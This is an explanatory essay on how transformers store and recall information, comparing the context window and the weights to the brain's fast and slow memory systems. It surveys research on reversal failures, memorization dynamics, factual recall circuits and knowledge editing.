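The weightings $a_n$ add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the best match dominates. An attention head computes the same weightings, using a "query" from the current position as the cue and "keys" from that position and earlier ones as the patterns. The head returns $\sum_n a_n v_n$, where $v_n$ is a separate "value" attached to key $n$.

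Suppose the memories of where someone parked today and yesterday overlap by 0.8, and the cue matches today's exactly. If each memory's weight were proportional to its match, today's would get 1/1.8 of the total, or 56%. With $\beta = 10$ it gets 88%, and with $\beta = 30$ it gets 99.8%. In a transformer $\beta$ is fixed at $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in a key, but training can increase the magnitude of the queries and keys, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$.

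Attention can therefore separate similar items when it reads them, whereas the dentate gyrus separates them when the brain stores them. Adding a token to the context window also leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged, so new items compete with old ones without overwriting them. The exponential seems to matter in practice, since *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) reports that standard transformers are far better at precise retrieval than a family of models that omit it and need less compute. The paper also compares hybrids of the two designs to complementary learning systems, which is another way to apply the theory.

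The link between attention and modern Hopfield networks is mathematically exact, but it only shows what an attention head can compute. A trained head may use that ability for something else. For instance, if its weightings are nearly equal, it averages a passage instead of recalling one item. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) also points out that a modern Hopfield network has no path from one memory to another. People need such a path to infer that A goes with C from the pairs A–B and B–C.

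Leibo and colleagues cite a closer match between transformer attention and an established model of the hippocampus and the cortex around it. But Gershman, Fiete and Irie note in *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) that this model learns its own position codes. It would not have produced units that behave like the brain's if it had used fixed position codes, as ordinary transformers typically do.

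There is a further problem for anyone who wants to use the link to support the context reading, which is that similar mathematics applies to weights. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that a linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory of its whole training history. If $x_n$ was the layer's input at training step $n$ and $e_n$ was the correction made at that step, the layer's output for a new input $x$ is

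$$y = x W_0 + \sum_n (x \cdot x_n)\, e_n$$

where $W_0$ is the weight matrix before training. The sum is the interference formula from the robin and penguin example, added up over every training step. In this sense the weights contain a record of every input, so a resemblance to associative memory can't tell us which part of a transformer is the fast store. The important difference is that this sum has no exponential to sharpen it. An input that overlaps with an old one by 0.8 receives 80% of the old correction, whether or not that correction is appropriate. The weights can keep two items apart only if the inputs to the layer already differ.

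### A fast store inside the weights

The inputs to an MLP layer's output weights are the activations of its neurons, and these could differ enough between texts. If two texts activate entirely different neurons, changing the output weights for one leaves the layer's output for the other unchanged. For the weights reading to hold, some items must have sparse codes of this kind, training must store those items in the weights within a few exposures, and general abilities must depend mainly on other weights.

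Different researchers support different parts of this theory. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, come closest to describing a fast store. They trained transformers on random strings of bits and concluded that the MLP layers store the strings themselves, while the attention heads provide reusable information about which string the model is reading. The models memorized faster with practice, and the largest one-layer model eventually learned some new strings from a single exposure.

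This only partly matches the theory, though. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to a new set of strings, the models lost the old ones, as expected of a network without good pattern separation. The strings also had no structure, so the models had no grammar or general knowledge to keep separate from them.

Merullo and colleagues offer a different kind of support, finding that the weight components that matter most for recitation tend to have low loss curvature when averaged over many texts. This would make sense if few other inputs depend on those components. But the finding concerns how the finished model uses its weights, so it doesn't show how quickly the model learned them.

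Attempts to cut memorized text out of a finished model assume that memorization and general ability rely on separate mechanisms, as Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Memorization Sinks*. They argue that ordinary training doesn't separate the two when the memorized text resembles the rest of the data. *Reason to Rote* (2025) similarly finds that the circuits a model uses for memorized answers include those it uses for general ones. Ghosal and colleagues propose creating the separation deliberately, by reserving certain neurons for each repeated text. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) takes a related approach, using "memory layers" with many slots and updating only the slots most relevant to a new fact. Both designs use the idea of sparse, separate codes, but neither is evidence that an ordinary transformer has them.

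Gershman and colleagues suggest a different division of labor in the brain: the hippocampus stores keys, which work like the index of a book, while the neocortex stores the content. Losing the keys would then make a memory hard to find without destroying it. If a transformer worked the same way, deleting the item-specific weights might leave the dangerous knowledge in place, where a different prompt could reach it.

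### Does a transformer need a fast store?

The 1995 argument depends on experiences arriving in order, so that a slow learner with no help would get focused practice instead of interleaved practice. In pretraining, developers shuffle the data, so text about penguins arrives among recipes, court rulings and text about robins. This shuffling provides the interleaving that replay provides in the brain, so the network doesn't need a fast store to protect its old knowledge.

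But shuffling can't help with the many texts that appear only once in the training data. Each of these gets one small weight update, whereas the hippocampus can replay a single event many times.

A simple calculation shows how a slow learner should treat common and rare items. Let each exposure close a fraction $r$ of the gap between the model's current answer and the correct one, and let other training undo a fraction $f$ of what the model has learned before the next exposure. With enough repetitions, the strength of the item just after an exposure settles at

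$$s = \frac{r}{1 - (1-r)(1-f)}$$

With $r = 0.05$, a common fact that loses 1% of its strength between exposures settles at 84% of full strength. A rare fact that loses half between exposures settles at just under 10%, no matter how many times it is repeated. A text that appears once reaches 5% and then fades. A transformer that was purely a slow learner should therefore recall common facts well and rare ones badly, and should reproduce almost no text that appeared only once in training.

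Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current text. It doesn't add a component because it would be useful, so this weakness is not in itself a reason to expect a fast store in the weights. Storing a text lowers the loss on later texts only when that text appears again, so there is some pressure towards storing repeated items, even arbitrary ones such as license notices. This argument is different from the one about interference, and it gives no particular reason to expect the network to store these items in separate weights.

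In ordinary use, transformers also have nothing like consolidation, because text in the context window doesn't change the weights unless a developer later trains on it. Xu and colleagues observe that such transfer from context to weights remains uncommon in deployed systems. Even "sleep-time compute" rewrites the text in the context without changing the weights. On the context reading, a deployed model has something like the two systems but usually lacks the process that connects them. On the weights reading, any transfer would have to happen during training, with repeated texts in the data serving as replay.

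A single system might also do both jobs. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) argues that networks built for slow, general learning can also store individual experiences, though slowly and in overlapping codes, and that this calls into question the need for two systems. So a model's ability to recite a rare text isn't by itself evidence for the weights reading. Evidence for that reading would have to show that the model learned the text quickly or stores it in a separate code.

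### Where the two readings disagree

Lampinen and colleagues predict, for example, that a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and on questions about whom Plato taught should be able to answer "Who did Plato teach?" whether or not the sentence is in its context window. If the sentence is there, the model should also be able to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" Without the sentence, it should generally fail on this reversed question, even though it has learned both the fact and how to reverse such statements. An external store that returns the sentence to the context window should allow the model to answer. The researchers allow for exceptions where other associations reveal the answer.

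Ghosal and colleagues predicted that a memorized text should build up in neurons reserved for it, because training on other texts keeps partly erasing it from shared neurons but can't erase it from the reserved ones. This fits the context reading better, because it assumes that ordinary weights have no protected part of their own. The remaining predictions in the table are inferences from the theory.

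| Question | Context reading predicts | Result against the context reading | Weights reading predicts | Result against the weights reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many exposures does a new fact need? | One in the context window, but many to enter the weights unless it fits existing knowledge | The weights store arbitrary items after one or two exposures | Few, even for arbitrary items | Arbitrary items always need many exposures |
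| Do facts and skills use different weights? | They share weights to varying degrees | One set of weights is essential for many unrelated facts and for no skills | Arbitrary facts have weights that skills don't need | All the weights that hold such facts also support skills |
| Are rare, unpredictable items easier to separate than common ones? | Somewhat, with a gradual change from one to the other | A sharp break between two groups of items | Yes, with a sharp break | Rare items are as hard to separate as common ones |
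| What happens when developers add a separate store? | Retrieval makes reversed questions answerable, and reserved neurons relieve the shared weights | Reversed questions still fail with retrieval, or the shared weights memorize as much as before | Little changes, because the network already has a store | The shared weights memorize much less than before |
| What does deleting item-specific weights cost? | Other knowledge suffers in proportion to its overlap with the item | Even closely related knowledge is unharmed | The items disappear, but skills and common facts survive | Skills or common facts suffer badly |

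Under the 2016 revision of the theory, the slow learner can pick up familiar kinds of fact quickly, so the number of exposures is informative only for material that fits nothing the model has already learned. The name of an invented company's chief executive is a doubtful case, because the name is arbitrary but the model has already learned that companies have chief executives. A random string is a better test, although training on other random strings may make a new one easier to learn.

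Finding facts and skills in different places would be only weak evidence for the weights reading, because the neocortex also has specialized regions and none of them is considered a second hippocampus. Finding that rare items are easier to remove would not settle much either. An odd string overlaps little with ordinary text, so even a pure slow learner would store it in a way that disturbs other knowledge less. A sharp break between two groups of items would be stronger evidence.

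Reversed questions are a good test of how closely a store in the weights would resemble the hippocampus. Pattern completion can start from any part of a memory, so "Aristotle" should retrieve "Plato taught Aristotle" as easily as "Plato" does. A model that fails the reversed question may still have a separate store in its weights, but one that works in only one direction, like a table that lists pupils by teacher.

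The side effects of deleting a fact are most relevant to removing dangerous knowledge. The interference formula predicts that, in a slow learner, reversing the weight change that taught one fact alters every other output by the same overlap as learning it did. Salehjahromi and colleagues report that nobody can yet delete one association from a language model without changing related knowledge. The context reading predicts this, but it would also be true if the separate weights existed and current methods were too crude to find them.

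## Learning a fact from the context window and learning it into the weights

If a prompt contains the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", a language model can use that fact at once, without any change to its weights. The context reading treats the context window as the fast store and all the weights as the slow learner. If this reading is right, the same fact should need many exposures to enter the weights, unless it fits what the model has already learned. It should also be less flexible once it is there. Researchers can test both predictions by giving a model the same information in a prompt and through training.

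### The reversal problem

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, new information either in its context window or through fine-tuning. One dataset, which Berglund and colleagues had built to study what they named the "reversal curse", has 3,600 short statements about invented celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gives the description and asks the model to pick the name from four options.

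Before seeing the statements, the model did about as well as guessing, which would give 25%. It answered nearly every question correctly with the statements in its context window, but almost none after fine-tuning on them. The score after fine-tuning is well below guessing, so it reflects more than missing knowledge. The dataset also includes celebrities whose names sometimes follow their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen in that position. A second test leaves less room for this bias. It uses 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the question is then whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The advantage of the context window was smaller on this test but still noticeable.

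The failure makes sense given the training loss. On "Plato taught Aristotle", the loss depends on the probability of "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", so gradient descent raises that probability. The loss doesn't depend on the probability of "Plato" after a question about Aristotle's teacher. By the interference formula, training on this sentence changes the answer to that question only as far as the inputs for Plato and Aristotle overlap, and any overlap moves the answer towards "Aristotle", which is wrong. When the sentence is in the context window, the vector at "Aristotle" can pick up information about "Plato" from earlier in the sentence, so an attention head that matches on "Aristotle" can retrieve the teacher's name.

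Fine-tuning does sometimes teach reversals. A third dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words in place of real ones so that the model can't rely on what it already knows. The facts form a hierarchy, and after fine-tuning the model answered reversed questions better than chance. A model that learns "birds include eagles" may also learn that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles with birds. Rumelhart's network got similar help from overlapping codes when it answered questions about the sparrow. Learning from the context window still gave better results overall, but it barely helped with categories that had only one stated fact in the training data.

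Lampinen and colleagues also closed most of the gap by having a model read the training text in its context window and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. They then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked about as well as putting the text in the context window, and in many cases better. This looks a bit like consolidation, since the context window supplies training material for the weights. It goes beyond replay, though, because the model adds conclusions that the original text doesn't state.

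In a preliminary experiment with a made-up procedure resembling differentiation, the model again did better with examples in its context window than after training on them, especially when there were few examples. The advantage of the context window therefore isn't limited to facts. All of these results come from one model, but other researchers have documented the failure on reversals in several models.

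### Information that a model can recite but not use

Reversal is one case of a wider problem. Lampinen and colleagues study latent learning, which means learning something that isn't needed now but may be useful later. They train transformers from scratch so that they control all the data the models receive.

The clearest test uses 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents define a codebook in full, some use it to encode a message, and some do both. For certain codebooks, a few pairs appear in the definition but never in an encoded message. After training, the model could recite the definitions and encode new messages from memory using the pairs that had appeared in encoded messages. It could also use the other pairs if the definition was in its context window. But when it had to encode a message from memory using only those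 other pairs, it scored close to zero, even though both the pairs and the skill of encoding were in its weights.

The researchers then added an "oracle", software that always places at least one relevant training document in the context window, usually among several irrelevant ones. With the oracle, the models did very well on both the codebooks and a similar test of reversals. Irrelevant documents alone did not substantially improve the results, so the benefit comes from the relevant document's content.

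Retrieval only works this well if the model has learned to use what it retrieves. In the reversal experiment, one training document in eight contained a statement together with its reversal. Without such documents, the model with the oracle got only about 12% of the reversed questions right, and about 6% in the equivalent codebook experiment. A real system also has to find the right document, which the oracle does automatically. In another experiment, agents had to find objects in a maze that they had often passed but never had as a goal. Retrieval helped them, but they still did much worse than with familiar goals.

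The reversal and codebook results support the context reading's prediction about adding a separate store. They also support the argument that a record of the original experience helps with questions that come up only later.

### How facts enter the weights

*The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of memorization over time, tracked how strongly a network had memorized an artificial string planted in its training data. Measured memorization jumped after each batch that contained the string, then fell until the string appeared again.

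Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found the same cycle for facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, and continued training them with added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The models saw a passage either once or ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, and the ten were either identical copies or paraphrases. Each exposure quickly raised the log probability of the correct words, and training on other text then undid part of the gain. Repetition raised the probability further because each new exposure came before the previous gain had disappeared.

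Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the gains were about equal. The 7-billion-weight model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-weight model, whereas longer pretraining made no significant difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that this cycle of learning and forgetting explains why models do badly on rare facts, which may recur too seldom for the gains to add up. The reserved neurons that Ghosal and colleagues propose use the same cycle.

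A model trained from scratch first goes through a stage in which exposure to a fact has almost no visible effect. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed just by reciting a biography.

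The model first learned how common each answer was. If 100 birthplaces are equally common, a model at this stage gives each a probability of 1%, for a loss of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The loss then stayed at the level expected from knowing only these frequencies, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model learned where each person was born only after the plateau. The slow learner in complementary learning systems theory also learns what many experiences share before it learns the exceptions.

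Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the attention heads. To learn someone's birthplace, the network must connect the error in its answer to that person's name. Early in training, the heads give little weight to the name when the model predicts an attribute, so most of the correction goes to irrelevant words. Attention to the name grows during the plateau. When the researchers restarted training but supplied attention patterns from a model that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

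In the same study, a trained model that was then taught about new people lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, while learning very little about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a network with a single MLP layer and no attention had similar losses on a simpler task, so the damage probably occurs mainly in the MLP layers. Mixing the old people into the new training data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

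This resembles the catastrophic interference that McCloskey and Cohen found with word pairs, and it would be expected from MLP layers without good pattern separation. However, the model had only 44 million weights outside its token vectors, and larger models seem to show less interference. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

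### Recited and recollected text

Language models memorize some texts after only a few repetitions. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied these texts in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and many intermediate versions. They count a text as memorized if the model, given the text's first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They call a memorized text "recited" if it appears more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it appears five times or fewer.

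To see what training does to a text, they split each change in its loss into contributions from different training examples. If an example subtracts the vector $u$ from the weights, and $\Phi$ is the gradient of the loss on the text, averaged over the step, then that example changes the loss by

$$-\Phi \cdot u = -\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi, u)$$

The cosine, which the paper calls alignment, measures how closely the example's weight update matches the direction that makes the text easier to predict. A negative value means that the example makes the text harder to predict. Alignment plays the same role as the overlap between robins and penguins, but it compares directions in weight space instead of inputs.

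Eichin and colleagues simulated an exposure to each text at many points in training, because tracing the real exposures would have taken too much computation. In Pythia-1B, the alignment between a text and its own update was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited texts through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected texts, and 0.18 for texts the model had not memorized. The model therefore learns more from each exposure to a memorized text. But updates from other training data worked against the recited texts, which explains why the model needs so many repetitions to memorize them. For recollected texts, the average alignment with those updates was near zero.

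Both effects were strongest in the lower layers. Updates from training on a text aligned best with that text there, especially in the MLP layers, and most of the damage to recited texts from other training data occurred in the first four layers.

Recollected texts had near-zero alignment with other training data, but so did texts the model never memorized, so this can't be what makes a rare text memorable. That casts doubt on interpreting the near-zero alignment as pattern separation, which would favor the weights reading, on which some weights work like a fast store. Another reason for doubt is that the loss on recollected texts was already lower than on the comparison texts by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. A text with five copies scattered at random has at most about a 5% chance of having appeared by then. Most of these texts were presumably easier to predict from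 the start, or had near-copies that an exact count misses.

Eichin and colleagues then tried to remove the memorized texts. They ranked the weights by how much each had helped lower the loss on 64 such texts, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. With rankings from as early as step 2,000, zeroing about one weight in 5,000 left the finished Pythia-1B able to reproduce almost none of the texts. With later rankings, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough, and this raised the loss on ordinary text by less than 0.1. They had to leave out the input token vectors, because zeroing those damaged ordinary prediction as much as memorization.

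This is a small change, but the test for memorization is easy to fail. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time, independently, would get 32 in a row right only 19% of the time, so a text can fail the test while the model still stores most of it. The researchers also ranked the weights using all 64 texts together, so the result does not show whether each text has its own weights.

One result suggests that the texts share a mechanism. With a single attention head in the first layer switched off, Pythia-1B could reproduce only 6 of the 64 texts. Its loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.25, so the typical probability it gave the correct token fell by 22%. Because so many of the texts depend on this head, it is more like part B of the invented company network, which every answer needed, than like a store for particular texts. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion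 weights or more.

### Can a model memorize a text it has seen once?

Large models sometimes reproduce text that seems to occur only once in their training data. If the weights could store arbitrary text after a single exposure, the interpretation based on context would be harder to defend.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked at the rarest 6% of the texts that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorized. They sorted them into four groups:

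- 54% followed a template, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt.
- 21% were variants of other texts, with different spacing or punctuation, for example.
- 17% continued an obvious pattern, such as a numbered sequence.
- 8% combined common patterns in a way that the prompt specified.

Either the model had seen more copies of the text than a count of exact copies suggests, or it could complete the text without having seen it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* had similarly reported that rare texts memorized by a model with 6 billion weights tended to be easy to complete.

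Huang and colleagues also tested this directly by inserting new 256-token passages into a single training batch and checking how much the model could reproduce over the next 200 steps. At its best, Pythia 6.9B reproduced about 12 tokens in a row, compared with about 5 when the researchers shuffled the tokens to remove the passage's structure. These figures come from batches of 128 examples. The model reproduced less of the ordinary passages when the batches were larger, and Pythia's own pretraining used batches of 1,024.

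One exposure does leave a trace, however. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) found that nearly all the models tested could tell studied sentences from new ones after a single exposure, even when the sentences were random strings of words. Suppose one exposure doubles the probability of every word in a 20-word sentence, from 10% to 20%. The sentence becomes about a million times more likely, which makes it easy to recognize, but the model would still almost never produce it unprompted. In the same experiments, studying random word strings also made normal sentences less likely, a sign of interference.

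In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned four families of open models on invented facts and found a gap between recognition and recall. The models could judge whether an answer was correct before they could supply it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts such as old basketball scores. A model that no longer states a fact may therefore still recognize it, which makes it harder to tell whether an attempt to remove the fact has worked.

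The one-exposure tests covered models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and today's leading models may well retain more. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small and large networks on a rare task at long intervals. The small networks improved briefly after each exposure and then lost the gain, while the large ones kept more of it and built on it at the next exposure. This happens because a large network has room for everything the common tasks require. Once it does those tasks well, its errors on them are small, so training on them changes the weights only slightly and overwrites less of the rare task. The researchers found the same pattern in OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights.

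In the simple calculation of an item's final strength in the weights, this corresponds to a smaller $f$, the share of an item's strength that other training undoes between exposures. With $r = 0.05$, lowering $f$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the final strength from just under 10% to 34%. A large enough model might therefore recite some arbitrary texts after very few exposures. Even then, it could still be learning slowly but with less interference, without a separate set of weights for such texts.

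### How well the context reading holds up

Models can use an arbitrary fact in the context window after one exposure, while the models tested so far have needed repetition to reproduce one from their weights. This difference supports the view that the context window acts as the fast learner. Training new facts into the weights can also damage old ones, which fits the idea that ordinary weights are a slow learner.

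The context window is a poorer match for the hippocampus in other ways. Lampinen and colleagues found that items interfere with one another as the context gets longer, and they gave the model only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets. New items in the context don't overwrite old ones, but the model can have trouble picking out the right ones.

Transformers are also better at finding rules in their context window than they should be if it were only a store of separate experiences. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* reports that transformers trained on simple artificial data mostly apply rules when generalizing from their weights and compare particular examples when generalizing from their context, as the 1995 theory would suggest. But models trained on natural language also generalize by rule from their context, and larger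 models do so more.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists several partial methods for moving what a model learns in context into its weights. One is to train the model to answer without a document as it would have answered with it. The essay suggests that the sharp boundary between the two kinds of learning may be a limitation, since the brain's learning systems operate over overlapping timescales.

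For removing knowledge from a model, where the knowledge is stored matters more than how quickly the model learned it. A model might need hundreds of exposures to learn a dangerous recipe and still store it in weights it uses for little else. The evidence on learning speed counts against a fast store in the weights, but it doesn't rule out separate storage for things a model learns slowly.

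## How a transformer recalls a fact

Researchers look for where a trained model stores facts by tracing individual facts through it. They mostly use short prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as the sport an athlete plays.

### From a name to an answer

Suppose the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" identifies him alone, so the model has to combine the two words. An early attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and the MLP layers there can respond to the full name. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized version in which the weights connect a feature for Michael Jordan directly to features for facts about him, so the facts are added to the vector whenever it contains the feature for his name.

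Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They found that early MLP layers add many attributes the model associates with the person to the vector at the last token of the name. Information about what is being asked, here the person's sport, moves to the last position of the prompt. Attention heads there use it to extract the matching attribute from the name's vector, and the model turns the result into a prediction.

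To see what the name's vector holds, Geva and colleagues converted it straight into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last block. For "Iron Man", the most likely tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical name also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. When they set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 to zero at the name's position, this share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

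They also blocked the last position from reading other parts of the prompt. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35 to 45% and had the largest effect in somewhat earlier layers, so information about the question seems to reach the last position before the answer does.

For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer added a vector at the last position whose top token was the model's final answer. The figure for MLP layers was 31%. In the name's own vector the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, which means that the heads were selecting it and not just passing on the strongest association. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some head already linked the name to the answer. Attention heads therefore seem to hold some facts themselves. (Converting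 vectors into tokens partway through a network is only an approximation, and it is least reliable in the early layers.)

The roles of MLP layers and attention vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, whereas attention matters more in models based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. The correct answer to some questions also depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that four open models handle these questions by two routes. The year can change the name's vector before the heads read it, or information about the year can go directly to the last position, where later MLP layers can then make the right answer more likely. The models used both routes for most prompts.

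A model's judgment of whether it knows an answer seems to form later than the answer itself. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing to this judgment and found the strongest signal about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 models. Earlier tracing work had located factual associations about one third of the way through.

### The weights as an associative memory

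The usual mathematical account of the enrichment step is an associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key $k_i$ stands for a name and the value $v_i$ for an attribute. The matrix is

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

where $v_i k_i^\top$ is a matrix containing every product of an entry of $v_i$ and an entry of $k_i$. Reading the memory with the key $k_j$ gives

$$W k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

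If the keys have length 1, the first term is the value stored with $k_j$. The rest is cross-talk, in which every other pair adds its value in proportion to the overlap between its key and $k_j$. The same kind of overlap caused training about penguins to change the network's answer about robins.

Suppose Jordan has the key (1, 0) and the value "basketball", and two other players have the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both with the value "baseball". Each of their keys overlaps with Jordan's by 0.6. Reading with Jordan's key gives "basketball" a score of 1 and "baseball" a score of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the memory returns the wrong sport.

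An MLP layer can avoid this error because its activation function isn't linear. The simplest design gives each athlete one neuron, with the athlete's key as its input pattern and the sport as its output pattern. If the neurons ignore any match below 0.7, Jordan's key activates only Jordan's neuron and there is no cross-talk. But this design needs as many neurons as there are athletes.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct a layer that shares its neurons among all the facts. It uses gating, as many current language models do, which means that each neuron takes two readings of its input and multiplies them. With random patterns $a_r$ and $g_r$, neuron $r$ has the activation $\phi_r(h) = (a_r \cdot h)(g_r \cdot h)$. The output weights are the same sum as before, except that the activations $\phi(k_i)$ replace the key $k_i$. With suitable scaling and enough neurons,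 the layer computes

$$f(h) = \sum_i \big(\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(h)\big)\, v_i \approx \sum_i (k_i \cdot h)^2\, v_i$$

Squaring reduces an overlap of 0.6 to 0.36. The score for "baseball" falls to 0.72, and "basketball" wins.

Almost every neuron in this layer contributes to every fact, but each fact has its own term in the output weights, $v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top$. Subtracting that term would delete the fact and leave the other terms unchanged. The fact occupies a direction in weight space, as in the two-weight network. In a real model, though, nobody knows the keys and values in advance, and training may not produce a separate term for each fact.

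For $F$ facts, $m$ neurons and vectors with $d$ entries, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer leads every competitor by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and the keys and values point in random directions. The layer has about $3md$ weights, so the number of facts it can hold grows almost in proportion to its size. Keys that cluster together cause more cross-talk and reduce the number. The lead also has to be comfortably above zero, because attention gives the MLP layer only an imprecise version of the key.

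They also prove that, if the examples meet a technical condition, one can rewrite any MLP layer as an associative memory of its own inputs and outputs after correcting for correlations between its neurons. This applies to a layer that adds numbers as well as one that looks up facts about athletes, so the proof can't show that a particular layer stores facts.

### How much a network can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. A fact that picks out one of $n$ equally likely answers carries $\log_2 n$ bits, so a sport chosen from eight carries 3 bits. Researchers usually train a model on invented facts and measure how much better it predicts them than it could by guessing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) uses facts with five attributes that together carry 11.9 bits, so the 4,130 facts that one model learned came to about 49,000 bits. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*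 (2024) instead lengthens a list of random facts until the share that the model can memorize falls below about 95%.

The common estimate of two bits per weight is an upper limit that assumes ideal training, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another estimate as high as 3.6. At two bits, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, or more than a billion of those five-attribute facts. Real models hold far fewer arbitrary facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the capacity available for these facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights, because training discourages pure memorization and structured knowledge takes up much of the space.

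These figures are evidence against the idea that every fact has its own neuron. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, a simple neuron has 8,192 weights, which can store about 16,000 bits. Using it to store a single 12-bit fact would leave more than 99.9% of that capacity unused. Garcia and colleagues make the same point about how storage scales. Models in experiments have reached the best possible rate, which a network with one neuron per fact could not do. A model that stores much less than it can hold could still have some dedicated neurons, perhaps for very famous people.

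### Knowledge neurons, tracing and editing

The idea that MLP layers store knowledge goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). It proposed that a neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the text and its output weights represent the tokens likely to come next. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", which they found by looking for neurons that influenced the model's answer across several wordings of the same fact. Amplifying or suppressing these neurons made the model more or less likely to state the fact.

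Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in the same year and found large effects in the MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They then built the editing method ROME, which treats the output weights of one MLP layer as an associative memory. A simplified version of the edit replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - W k)\, k^\top}{k \cdot k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by the key $k$ returns exactly $v_{\text{new}}$. The outputs for other names shift in proportion to the overlap between their keys and $k$. ROME uses statistics about many other subjects to reduce these shifts.

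The edits worked, and many researchers took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the facts were. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely predicts where edits succeed, which undercut that conclusion. ROME usually edits layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, and these edits succeeded even for the many facts that tracing placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

To test whether location matters more for deleting a fact than for overwriting it, Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a true fact and strengthening one. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing result explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. The link was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer to a deliberately garbled name, which is close to what tracing itself measures. They tentatively suggest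 that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so.

This result also weakens the case for knowledge neurons. If researchers can change an answer by editing parts of the network that don't store the fact, then changing an answer by adjusting certain neurons doesn't show that those neurons store the fact.

### Why the athlete lookup resists explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team narrowed the athlete lookup down to five MLP layers, then tried to break the process into steps a person could understand. An image classifier has such steps, since some of its neurons detect edges and a person can follow how the edges combine into shapes. The team found nothing comparable in the lookup and argues that researchers should not expect to.

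When matching athletes to their sports is purely a memorization task, no general property of a name helps predict the sport, so the only useful features are specific to one athlete or a few. A neuron can combine these features, but the combination usually has no simpler meaning.

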